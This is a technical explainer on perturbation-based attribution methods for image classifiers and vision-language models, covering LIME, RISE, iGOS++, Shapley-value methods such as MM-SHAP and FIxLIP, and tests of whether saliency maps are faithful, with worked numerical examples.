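Two runs of LIME on the same photograph and answer can produce different maps. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty, including the random draw of masks. With 1,000 masks and 200 superpixels, the regression has only five samples for each coefficient, so a different random seed can change the ranking of superpixels.

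In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) traced some weak maps to how LIME's image software draws its masks. The software keeps each superpixel with probability one half. With 50 superpixels, about 97% of the masks keep between 18 and 32, and masks that keep 45 or more practically never occur. LIME therefore takes hardly any samples near the original photograph, where it is meant to describe the model's behaviour.

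This matters most when the model fails on half-hidden images. All the target scores are then close to zero, so the regression has almost no variation to explain. Rashid and colleagues show this with a photograph of a hyena. LIME highlighted particular regions with 50 superpixels, but the coefficients became small and nearly uniform as the number rose to 200. The fill can make this worse. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, greying out the surroundings of a freight car lowered its probability from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still visible.

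Rashid and colleagues' remedy is stratified sampling. For each mask, their software first draws a probability between 0 and 1, then keeps each superpixel with that probability. Masks that keep 5, 25 or 45 of 50 superpixels become equally common. To estimate the same coefficients as ordinary LIME, the software multiplies the weight of each mask by a correction factor

$$\frac{k+1}{2^k} \binom{k}{m}$$

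where $k$ is the number of superpixels and $m$ is the number kept. They tested this on 150 ImageNet photographs with 50 to 200 superpixels, running each setting ten times. The target scores covered a wider range, the coefficients differed more from one another, and the linear model had a better $R^2$ on average.

None of these measures shows that the maps became more faithful. The correction factor also undoes much of the change. With 50 superpixels, it multiplies the weight of a mask that keeps 25 of them by 5.7, and that of a mask that keeps 45 by about one ten-millionth. The fit then effectively relies on fewer samples, which alone can make the coefficients more varied and $R^2$ higher. Leaving out the factor would give the rare masks real influence, but the coefficients would no longer estimate the same thing as ordinary LIME.

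Fixing the random seed makes a map repeatable but not more reliable. It is better to run LIME with several seeds, compare the rankings, and draw more masks if the rankings disagree. More masks don't remove the dependence on the kernel width or the segmentation, because these determine which coefficients LIME estimates.

### Choosing regions on scanned documents

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measured how much the segmentation matters. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. They compared two standard superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with regular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the text. They used black for hidden regions in every case.

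| Regions | Agreement between runs | $R^2$ | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, background as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
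| Text boxes, background in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Agreement is the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page. Text boxes had the best insertion and deletion scores, and Telnoff and colleagues concluded that the regions should follow the structure of the document. However, the 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the text, produced the most repeatable maps. Its sixteen coefficients are easier to estimate than several hundred, and the study found that agreement fell as the number of regions grew. Insertion and deletion scores are also hard to compare across segmentations, because each test removes or restores regions of a different size.

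The table also shows that a high $R^2$ does not guarantee a good explanation. Text boxes with a single background region had the highest $R^2$ but the worst deletion score. When Telnoff and colleagues divided the background more finely, from a 10 × 10 to a 30 × 10 grid, agreement fell from 0.763 to 0.615 while $R^2$ rose from 0.244 to 0.285, probably because a regression with more coefficients can fit more of the noise in its own samples. Testing the linear model on new masks would keep this noise from inflating $R^2$.

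Segmentation can also hide a shortcut. Many pages in RVL-CDIP carry identification codes that reveal their category, and earlier studies found that classifiers rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand and found that LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of these 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. SLIC often merges a small code with the blank paper around it, which dilutes the code's score.

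The comparison favours text boxes because it includes only pages where the code had already ranked first when text boxes were used. Covering only the code on each page would have shown more directly whether the prediction depended on it. The same problem could affect a VLM that reads forms or screenshots, though the study tested only a classifier.

### Averaging random masks with RISE

RISE does without both superpixels and regression. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the average target score over all the random masks that keep it:

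$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1 \right] \approx \frac{1}{N \, \mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i) \, M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $M_i$ is one of $N$ masks, and $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. To make a mask, the software fills a 7 by 7 grid with random ones and zeros, enlarges it smoothly until it is slightly larger than the image, and cuts out a piece at a random offset. The enlargement softens the edges, which leaves many pixels dimmed rather than removed. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that describing the score as a plain average is accurate only if one ignores these intermediate values.

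In the two-dog example, the left dog scores (0.90 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.89 and the right dog scores 0.885. A patch of lawn that has no effect scores 0.69, the average over all four masks, so a RISE score has to be compared with the rest of the map, not with zero. The left dog scores 0.20 more than the lawn, which is half the dog's coefficient in the equally weighted linear model. If masks keep each region independently with probability 1/2, RISE and equally weighted LIME rank the regions in the same order, apart from sampling noise.

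On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, RISE had an insertion score of 0.727, against 0.694 for LIME, 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.662 for a sliding square. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks for RISE but only 1,000 for LIME, so some of the difference may come from the larger sample. They also report that RISE maps can be noisy, especially when objects in the image differ in size.

RISE can explain mistakes as well as correct answers. In a photograph of several sheep, the map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues also applied the method to a captioning model. They fixed the start of a sentence and measured the probability of the next word under each mask. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", this gave separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". The same procedure works for a generative VLM.

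### Searching for a mask with iGOS++

LIME and RISE draw masks at random, whereas optimisation methods search for a mask that changes the output as much as possible while hiding as little as possible. These methods follow gradients from the target score back to the mask, so they need access to the model's internals. In the example with two dogs, the ordinary gradient helps little at the start because fading one dog hardly changes the answer. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) introduced I-GOS, which instead uses integrated gradients because they are more likely to lead the search past masks that barely change the score.

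Its successor, iGOS++, looks for pixels that remove the answer when hidden and restore it when they are the only ones visible. Xing and colleagues adapted it to free-form answers, using the summed log-probability of the tokens that depend on the image as the target $f$. Their mask $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with blur. The search minimises

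$$f(M) - f(1 - M) + \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - M \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 e^{-\gamma t} \lVert 1 - M \rVert_2 + \lambda_3 \, \text{BTV}(M)$$

The first term is the score after hiding the marked pixels, and the second is the score when only those pixels remain visible. The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the hidden area small, and the BTV penalty keeps the mask smooth. The $\lambda_2$ term stabilizes the search in its early steps and shrinks as the step number $t$ grows. Since important pixels have values of $M$ near 0, the heat map shows $1 - M$.

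If we use the probability of "yes" as the target and ignore the penalties, hiding neither dog gives 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Hiding only the left dog gives 0.87 − 0.88 = −0.01, and hiding both gives 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. With moderate penalties, the best mask therefore marks both dogs. A search for only the smallest area that preserves the answer could mark just the left dog, since that dog alone gives 0.88.

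Xing and colleagues tested their maps on MMVP, a set of questions about image pairs that CLIP confuses. On LLaVA-OneVision, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, their method scored 0.778 on insertion, compared with 0.589 for the next best method. On LLaVA-1.5, the lead was only 0.811 to 0.805. These tests favour their method because it searches for masks with good insertion and deletion scores. The search is also sensitive to its settings. Raising $\lambda_2$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered the insertion score on LLaVA-1.5 from 0.811 to 0.705.

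Xing and colleagues then used the maps to compare VLMs. Results differed significantly between vision encoders (p = 0.0008) but did not differ significantly with the language model's size (p = 0.121). They also judged by eye whether the highlighted regions made sense for 100 questions. The models often failed spatial and reasoning questions even when the map highlighted a sensible region, and sometimes answered correctly when it highlighted an irrelevant one. In one case, LLaVA-OneVision wrongly called a flower yellow, and the map showed why by highlighting the pistil instead of the petals.

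A correct answer with an odd map is harder to interpret, because the model may have used an unexpected cue or the search may have produced a poor mask. The method also has little signal to use when blurring the photograph barely changes the answer. Xing and colleagues removed such cases for this reason, so their comparison of methods covers only 35% of the questions in MMVP and between 34% and 47% in two other benchmarks.

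Even a good mask shows only which regions matter, not whether the answer depends on all of them. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review by the group that developed I-GOS and iGOS++, reports that classifiers can reach a confident prediction in several separate ways for a significant number of images. The group therefore developed structured attention graphs. The method searches for several sets of regions, and the graph shows how the classifier's confidence changes with different combinations. For "Is there a dog?", such a graph could show that either dog is enough. In the group's user studies, people understood a classifier's decisions better with these graphs than with ordinary heat maps, but took longer to read them.

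## Dividing credit between patches and words with SHAP

LIME's coefficients depend on a kernel width that the user chooses. SHAP replaces this choice with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. In a vision-language model, image patches and words are part of the same game, so their scores are on the same scale. Researchers have therefore added up the scores for each modality to estimate how much a model relies on the image and how much on the text.

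### Averaging over every order

With only two players, the whole image and the whole text, one can do the calculation by hand. Suppose the target is the probability of "Two" and someone measures it in four conditions:

| Input | Probability of "Two" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Image only | 0.3 |
| Text only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Adding the image to a blank input raises the probability by 0.2, from 0.1 to 0.3. Adding it when the text is already there raises the probability by 0.3, from 0.6 to 0.9. The Shapley value of the image is the average of the two, 0.25. The text adds 0.5 if it is added first and 0.6 if it is added second, so its value is 0.55. The two values add up to 0.8, which is the difference in probability between the full input and the blank one.

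The image adds more when the text is present, and the interaction term measures how much more:

$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{image}) - v(\text{text}) + v(\text{neither}) = 0.9 - 0.3 - 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.1$$

A positive interaction means that the image and text have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one often means that they overlap. The Shapley value assigns half of the interaction to each, so the image's 0.25 consists of the 0.2 it adds alone and 0.05 from the interaction. The two Shapley values alone don't show this split. VTRACE uses the same four measurements to balance its image and text scores.

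With $n$ parts, the Shapley value of part $j$ is the average of what it adds over all $n!$ orders in which the parts could arrive. Many orders put the same set $S$ of parts before $j$, so one can group them:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all parts, and $v(S)$ is the target score when only the parts in $S$ are visible.

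The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these four axioms. The values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the full score minus the blank-input score. Two parts with the same effect in every combination get the same value. A part that never changes the target gets zero. If the target is the sum of two scores, each part's value is the sum of its values for those scores. The same holds for differences, so the map for the logit of "Two" minus the logit of "Three" is the first logit's map minus the second's. The axioms guarantee that the measured scores are divided consistently, but not that a half-masked photograph is a sensible input.

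Each part can be visible or hidden, so an exact calculation requires the model's output for all $2^n$ combinations. Ten parts require 1,024 runs, and forty require about a trillion. The two-dogs example has 262 tokens, so the number of runs would have 79 digits.

One solution is to use fewer parts. PixelSHAP, which Goldshmidt proposed in 2025, treats all the pixels of an object as one player. It needs a separate segmentation model to find the objects, and an object that this model misses gets no score of its own. If the segmentation model divides the photograph into two dogs, a fence, the lawn and the sky, an exact calculation takes only 32 runs of the vision-language model.

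### Estimating the values from fewer runs

Permutation sampling follows the definition directly. The software draws a random order, starts from the blank input and restores the parts one at a time, recording how much the target changes at each step. It repeats this with other orders and averages the changes for each part. With 50 regions, 100 orders take about 4,900 model runs. The changes within each order add up to the full score minus the blank-input score. The estimated values do too, however few orders the software draws, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual values are accurate.

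KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper on SHAP, resembles LIME more closely. It also fits a linear model to randomly masked inputs, but the weight of a mask that keeps the set $S$ is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{|S|} \, |S| \, (n - |S|)}$$

The formula gives infinite weight to the blank input and the full one, so the linear model has to reproduce both scores exactly. When the model is fitted to all possible masks with these weights, its coefficients are the Shapley values.

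LIME gives more weight to masks close to the full photograph, whereas KernelSHAP gives a mask that keeps one region the same weight as a mask that hides one. If software divides a photograph into 50 regions and draws masks in proportion to their KernelSHAP weights, about 23% of the masks keep or hide exactly one region. Only 14% keep between 18 and 32 regions, compared with about 97% in LIME's image software. KernelSHAP therefore depends more than LIME on the model's output for nearly empty images.

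The choice of weights changes the result. Suppose a model's score is 1 if three particular regions are all visible and 0 otherwise. KernelSHAP gives each region 1/3. LIME with equal weights gives each region 1/4, since the average score is 1/4 with the region visible and 0 with it hidden. The LIME coefficients add up to only 0.75, although the score rises from 0 to 1. With equal weights, LIME computes the Banzhaf value, also from game theory, which averages what a part adds over all combinations of the other parts instead of over all orders of adding the parts.

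For the question "Is there a dog?", KernelSHAP gives the two dogs the same coefficients as equally weighted LIME, 0.405 and 0.395. Unlike LIME's linear model, KernelSHAP's matches the measured probabilities when both dogs are hidden and when both are visible. Its error is all in the other two masks, where only one dog is visible. It predicts about 0.50 for these, but the measured probabilities are close to 0.90.

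### The share of the image and the share of the text

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, added up Shapley values to measure how much a model uses each type of input. Their method scores every text token and image patch, then divides the total size of the text scores by the total size of all scores:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

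The image share is one minus the text share. Both use absolute values because the model is also using a patch when that patch lowers the target. To hide a part of the input, the software sets a patch's pixels to zero or replaces a word with a mask token. It also adjusts the patch size so that there are roughly as many patches as text tokens, which meant 16 patches for most images. For $p$ tokens and patches, it samples only $2p + 1$ combinations, or about 81 for a typical caption, which is few for estimating 40 values. Parcalabescu and Frank used ten times as many for their individual maps. Their printed formula for the Shapley value also has $(n-1)!$ where it should have $n!$, which makes every value $n$ times too large but doesn't affect the shares.

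Earlier studies had removed or swapped the image and measured how far accuracy fell. This method fails when the model's answer is already wrong, because accuracy cannot fall further even if the image caused the mistake. Shapley values explain the model's output score, so they work for both right and wrong answers. In one test, Parcalabescu and Frank changed the numbers in captions so that a preference for small numbers no longer helped. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, but its text share hardly changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%.

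The tests covered LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. On matching photographs and captions, the text share was 35.5% for LXMERT, 50.3% for CLIP and between 56.6% and 64.1% for the ALBEF models. This contradicted the view that all such models rely more on the same modality. LXMERT's text share rose to 62.8% when the caption belonged to a different photograph, so the share also depends on the inputs.

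In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) extended the method to four generative VLMs with 7 billion parameters each. When an answer has several tokens, each input part gets a separate Shapley value for each output token. The method rescales the values for each output token so that their absolute values add up to 1, then averages them over the answer. A token that follows from grammar therefore counts as much as the token that answers the question.

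They also asked the models to explain their answers and compared the input parts behind the answer with those behind the explanation. If $c^A$ and $c^E$ are the lists of averaged contributions for the two texts, the measure, called CC-SHAP, is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{c^A \cdot c^E}{\lVert c^A \rVert \, \lVert c^E \rVert}$$

It is 1 if the same parts contribute in the same proportions, 0 if the two patterns are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. The table shows the results for 100 questions about photographs.

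| Model | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation after the answer | Text share, reasoning before the answer | CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% | 0.12 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% | 0.43 |

The image contributed more to explanations than to answers, which Parcalabescu and Frank see as an inconsistency in the models. It may also reflect a difference between the tasks, since an explanation usually describes things in the photograph, while the question already restricts the answer to a colour or a number. CC-SHAP measures whether the answer and explanation draw on the same parts of the input, so a model can score well even if those parts are irrelevant. The scores also depend on the format. On multiple-choice questions about captions,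 the averages for BakLLaVA and both LLaVA-NeXT models were slightly below zero, and mPLUG-Owl3's was 0.12.

CC-SHAP had an advantage over tests that edit the input and check whether the answer changes. On free-form answers, several of those tests rated either 0% or 100% of the examples as consistent, because it is hard to decide automatically whether a reworded answer still means the same thing. CC-SHAP is slow, though, taking about 25 minutes for one example on a data-centre GPU with the LLaVA-NeXT models, which process each image at several resolutions. All four models tested came out between October 2023 and August 2024, so the percentages don't describe today's VLMs.

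### Frames and words in video questions

A long video has far too many visual tokens to treat each as a player, so Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, used whole frames and whole words. They counted the question and the answer options as separate types of input. They tested six video models, from FrozenBiLM and InternVideo (both 2022) to VideoLLaMA3 (2025), on subsets of 50 to 60 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They replaced hidden frames with black ones and hidden words with spaces, and used 5,000 combinations for each explanation. They explained the logit of the correct option's letter, even when the model had chosen another option.

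They then masked all of the video or all of the question and measured accuracy. The table gives the results for four of the models on EgoSchema, a dataset of first-person videos.

| Model | Accuracy | Video share | Question share | Accuracy change without video | Accuracy change without question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56% | 11% | 18% | −18 points | +2 points |
| LLaVA-Video | 72% | 15% | 15% | −26 points | +4 points |
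| LongVA | 48% | 12% | 13% | −10 points | −6 points |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 70% | 30% | 14% | −26 points | −6 points |

The answer options account for the rest, which was more than half for all four models. For LLaVA-Video, the video and the question have the same share, but masking the video lowers accuracy by 26 points while masking the question does not lower it. VideoLLaMA3's video share is twice as large, yet masking the video lowers its accuracy by the same 26 points. With 50 questions, each answer is worth two points, so the small changes mean little, but a 26-point drop is 13 fewer correct answers.

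Pollard and Wray also calculated shares from the average score per frame and per word, so that a long video doesn't get a large share just because it has many frames. On EgoSchema, this lowers VideoLLaMA3's video share from 30% to 14%. They conclude that the models undervalue frames compared with text. But averaging can understate the video's contribution, because neighbouring frames often show the same thing. If ten identical frames together contribute 0.8 and any one of them would have the same effect alone, each gets 0.08. A word with a score of 0.4 then looks five times as important as a frame, although the video contributed twice as much as the word.

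The shares also change with the test format. When Pollard and Wray added wrong options taken from other questions, the average contribution of the answer words fell, while the contribution of the frames and question words rose. With ten extra options, masking the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema by 40 points instead of 26. The same model could no longer do as well by comparing the options with one another.

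### What a large text share means

The text share depends partly on how many parts the image and text are divided into, so a share of 87% does not by itself show that a model ignores the image. Suppose a model scores 1 if it has the photograph and all three words of a short question, and 0 otherwise. Each of the four parts gets a Shapley value of 1/4, so the text share is 75%, even though the model always scores 0 without the photograph. If we divide the photograph into nine patches and the model needs all of them, each of the twelve parts gets 1/12 and the text share falls to 25%.

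Parcalabescu and Frank limit this effect by matching the number of patches to the length of the text. This makes their comparisons between models more even, but a patch covering a sixteenth of a photograph is still not equivalent to a word. In a generative VLM, the text also includes instructions, such as a request to answer with one letter, which can account for much of the probability of any letter. Similarly, the question "How many dogs are there?" gets credit for making a number a likely answer, unless the target is a contrast between two numbers.

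Taking absolute values can raise or lower a modality's share. In the example with two players, the image has 0.25 of the total 0.80, or 31%. If that 0.25 came from patches contributing +0.45 and −0.20, their absolute values would add up to 0.65 and the image's share would be 54%. Sampling errors have a similar effect because they don't cancel out without their signs. If 256 visual tokens all had a true value of zero but their estimates were off by 0.002 on average, the absolute values would add up to 0.51. With the text at 0.55, the image would appear to have nearly half of the influence.

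The results also depend on how we blank out the image. If we blur the photograph instead of blacking it out, and two dog-like shapes remain visible, the "text only" probability might be 0.8 instead of 0.6. With the other three numbers unchanged, the image's Shapley value would fall from 0.25 to 0.15 and its share from 31% to 19%, because the blurred image still helps the model. If instead only the score for "neither" changed, from 0.1 to 0.3, the interaction term would triple.

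*SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) uses a related measure, which divides a model's accuracy over a whole dataset between types of input. When all inputs are missing, it uses the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, because a model's response to an all-zero input depends on arbitrary details of its training. This baseline is reasonable for accuracy, but it has no direct equivalent for the probability of one answer to one question.

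Asking the question again without the photograph tests more directly whether the model ignores it. In the two-player example, removing the photograph lowers the probability of "Two" from 0.9 to 0.6, so the model uses the photograph even though the text has 69% of the credit. Shares of credit are more useful for comparing conditions that keep the model, the division into parts and the blank input the same.

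### Scoring pairs of patches and words

A single score for each patch or word can't show which word a patch supported. Suppose CLIP compares a photograph of a dog and a cat with the caption "a dog beside a cat". A good map highlights both animals, and both nouns get high scores. The map would look the same if CLIP had matched "dog" with the cat and "cat" with the dog. To tell these cases apart, one has to score pairs of patches and words.

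Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, do this with a method called FIxLIP. It fits a regression to masked inputs, as LIME and KernelSHAP do, but adds a term for every pair of parts:

$$\hat{v}(S) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in S} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} e_{ij}$$

For the two players, the coefficients are 0.1 for the constant, 0.2 for the image, 0.5 for the text and 0.1 for the pair. These fit all four measurements exactly. For the question "Is there a dog?", the coefficients are 0.78 and 0.77 for the two dogs and −0.75 for the pair. The large negative term shows that either dog alone is enough for the answer, which the separate scores of 0.405 and 0.395 could not show.

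FIxLIP keeps each part with probability $p$ when it draws masks. A value of 0.7 favours nearly complete inputs, which resemble CLIP's training data more than nearly empty ones do. One can still make an ordinary map by scoring each part as its own coefficient plus $p$ times the sum of its pair terms. With $p = 0.5$, the image gets 0.25 and the text 0.55, as before. With $p = 0.7$, the inputs are more realistic, but the scores become 0.27 and 0.57, which add up to 0.84 instead of the exact total of 0.80.

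Baniecki and colleagues tested whether maps could match words to objects by combining four ImageNet photographs into one picture and naming one to four of the objects in the text. A random explanation scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. On CLIP, ordinary Shapley values fell from 0.70 with one named object to 0.37 with four, and Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method for CLIP, fell from 0.68 to 0.28. These drops show a limit on what single scores can express and don't imply that the methods estimated their scores badly. FIxLIP stayed at about 0.84. XCLIP, which scores only pairs of one patch and one word, did even better with four objects (0.92), but it did poorly on insertion and deletion because it leaves out the effects of individual patches and words, as well as pairs within the image or the text.

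In one photograph, the strongest pair was the caption word "doll" and an image patch containing the word "dollar". CLIP had given the image and caption a high similarity score partly because the two words are spelled alike. A map with one score per patch could have highlighted the same patch without showing which caption word it matched.

With 196 patches and 30 text tokens there are 25,425 pairs, so FIxLIP can first select the 72 patches and tokens with the largest individual scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs. Because CLIP encodes images and text separately, FIxLIP can also combine a thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions into a million similarity scores with only 2,000 encodings. On SigLIP-2, a newer dual encoder, this made the model runs more than 20 times as fast and the whole procedure about five times as fast. A generative VLM processes image and text together, so it would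 need a separate run for every combination.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) reports that a method called ProxySHAP estimates the same interactions more efficiently. It did better than the original regression on insertion and deletion, tested on 200 pairs of photographs and captions with 1,000 to 100,000 runs of CLIP per pair. Learned approximations such as FastSHAP instead use a network trained to predict Shapley values directly.

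MultiSHAP scores pairs of patches and words in models that answer questions as well as in dual encoders. Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, tested it on CLIP, ViLT (an older model for visual questions) and GestaltMML, a model that diagnoses rare diseases from photographs of faces. For a patch $i$ and a word $j$, it averages

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

over random sets $S$ of other parts. This is the interaction term from the two-player example, calculated against many backgrounds. The paper calls it a Shapley interaction, but its printed algorithm draws the sets uniformly, which gives Banzhaf interactions. With 49 patches and 128 random sets, each example took 70 seconds on a laptop.

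In one example, ViLT correctly answers "no" to the question "Are both dogs white?" about a photograph of a white dog and a brown one. The pairs involving the white dog mostly have negative scores. Wang and Wang say that the model filtered out misleading evidence, but a simpler explanation is that a white dog supports "yes", so it lowers the score for "no" when the word "white" is also present. A negative interaction measures a pair's effect on the target and doesn't show that the model suppressed anything.

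They also calculate the share of the total interaction that is positive and treat values above 0.5 as a sign of cooperation between image and text. With 500 examples per dataset, the dataset averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.56. Random errors around zero would give about 0.5, so these averages are hard to interpret without a comparison with noise. The share also didn't separate right answers from wrong ones in the published examples. ViLT was right on questions with shares of 0.57 and 0.41, and wrong on questions with shares of 0.62 and 0.42.

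## Testing whether a map is faithful

Almost any method can produce a map that looks sensible, so a test of faithfulness has to change something and measure the result. One can replace the map with a random one, scramble the model's weights, or hide the regions the map ranks highest. Tests that need few model runs come first, because a map that fails them doesn't justify the many runs the others need. Comparing the map with regions people have marked comes last, because it tests only plausibility.

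### A random map for comparison

A map's test score means little until it is compared with the score of a map that contains no information about the model. The simplest way to make such a map is to shuffle the real map's values among the patches. This comparison is unfair because most real maps consist of smooth blobs, and hiding a blob can remove a whole dog, whereas hiding scattered patches leaves parts of everything visible. Shifting the real map by a random distance and wrapping it around the edges is fairer because it keeps the map's shape. It also helps to compare against a map made for a different photograph, since photographers tend to put objects in the middle and a blob there may score well on any picture.

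Comparing a saliency map with one random map is not enough, because the random map may score well or badly by luck. Against 99 random maps, an uninformative map has only a 5% chance of ranking in the top five of all 100.

### Randomising the model's weights

A faithful map should change when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested for this by replacing the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. Randomising the upper layers changed Grad-CAM's maps but hardly changed those from guided backpropagation, a gradient method popular at the time. Guided backpropagation's maps mostly reflect outlines in the photograph.

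In a generative VLM, one can randomise the language model and leave the vision encoder alone. The target is still the logit of "Two", although the model now assigns it more or less at random. If the map still highlights both dogs, the pattern comes from the encoder's features, not from how the language model uses them. Plain attention rollout always fails a milder version of the test, which randomises only the output matrix that turns the last vector into logits. The answer becomes meaningless, but the map is unchanged because rollout never uses that matrix.

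Binder and colleagues argued in 2023 that randomising a model's layers from the top leaves much of the activity in the lower layers intact, so a good map may keep some of its shape. They also argued that the usual similarity measures favour noisy methods. A method that outputs new noise every time would pass the test perfectly, so passing doesn't confirm that a map is good, though the test can still expose a bad one.

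### Deletion and insertion

Deletion hides the parts of the image in the order of their scores, highest first, and records the target score after each step. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the parts in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 f(I \setminus I_k, T)\, dk, \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 f(I_\varnothing \cup I_k, T)\, dk$$

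Here $I$ is the image, $T$ is the prompt, $I_k$ is the top-ranked fraction $k$ of the image's parts, and $I_\varnothing$ is the blank image. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose the photograph of two dogs has four regions: the left dog, the right dog, the lawn and the sky. The probability of "Two" is 0.80 with both dogs visible, 0.20 with one and 0.05 with none. The lawn and sky have no effect on it.

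| Order of the regions | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs first | 0.181 | 0.556 | 0.375 |
| Average of all orders | 0.331 | 0.331 | 0 |
| Dogs last | 0.556 | 0.181 | −0.375 |

For random maps, the difference in the last column averages zero. Hiding a random 30% of the image leaves the same kind of input as restoring a random 70%, so the deletion and insertion areas are equal on average. The chance level for each separate score depends on the model. A deletion score of 0.33 is chance level here, but it would be good for a model that stays confident until most of the image is gone.

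Both scores depend only on the order of the regions. A map that gave the left dog 0.26, the right dog 0.25, the lawn 0.25 and the sky 0.24 would score as well as one that gave the lawn and sky nothing, provided it broke the tie in favour of the dog. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which Yuan and colleagues report alongside the ordinary scores, corrects for this. At each step it compares the share of the total attribution still in the image with the share of the drop in the target's probability still to come, and penalises any mismatch. Removing the left dog causes 80% of the total drop, but the nearly uniform map gives that dog only 26% of the attribution.

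Overlapping evidence also affects what the deletion and insertion scores mean. If an image contains two dogs and the question is "Is there a dog?", hiding one dog barely changes the model's output. The deletion score therefore depends on when the lower-ranked dog disappears, and the insertion score depends on when the higher-ranked one returns. A map that finds only one of the dogs can do well on insertion and badly on deletion, which is a reason to publish both scores.

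### Comparing scores with measured effects

A more direct test is to hide one region at a time, measure how much the target output drops, and correlate these drops with the map's scores. Abnar and Zuidema used this test on words when they compared rollout with raw attention. Shuffling the scores among the regions shows how large a correlation can arise by chance.

Yuan and colleagues include a small test of this kind for VTRACE, their method of tracing evidence through a model's reasoning. They blurred one patch at a time, measured how much less likely the model's whole response became, and calculated what share of the total effect came from the top 20% of each map's patches. In two of the four examples shown, VTRACE's share was 0.50 and 0.42, compared with 0.46 and 0.35 for the best competing method. In the third, VTRACE tied with another method, and in the fourth it did slightly worse because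 it highlighted a player and the edge of a table as well as the balls. Four chosen examples aren't enough to rank the methods.

Hiding patches one by one also misses evidence that neighbouring patches share. Hiding random groups of regions avoids this. The map's prediction of the drop is then the sum of the group's scores. However, no map with one score per region can predict every drop when regions contribute overlapping evidence. In the earlier example of "Is there a dog?", scores that fit the removal of each dog alone add up to far less than the drop from removing both. A poor correlation between predicted and actual drops may therefore mean that the map is wrong or that one score per region can't describe the model's behaviour.

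### Overlap with regions that people have marked

If annotators have outlined the dogs, one can measure how much of the heat map lies inside the outlines. This needs no further runs of the model. But the outlines show where a person would look, so if the model counted the dogs from their shadows on the lawn, a perfectly faithful map would score low.

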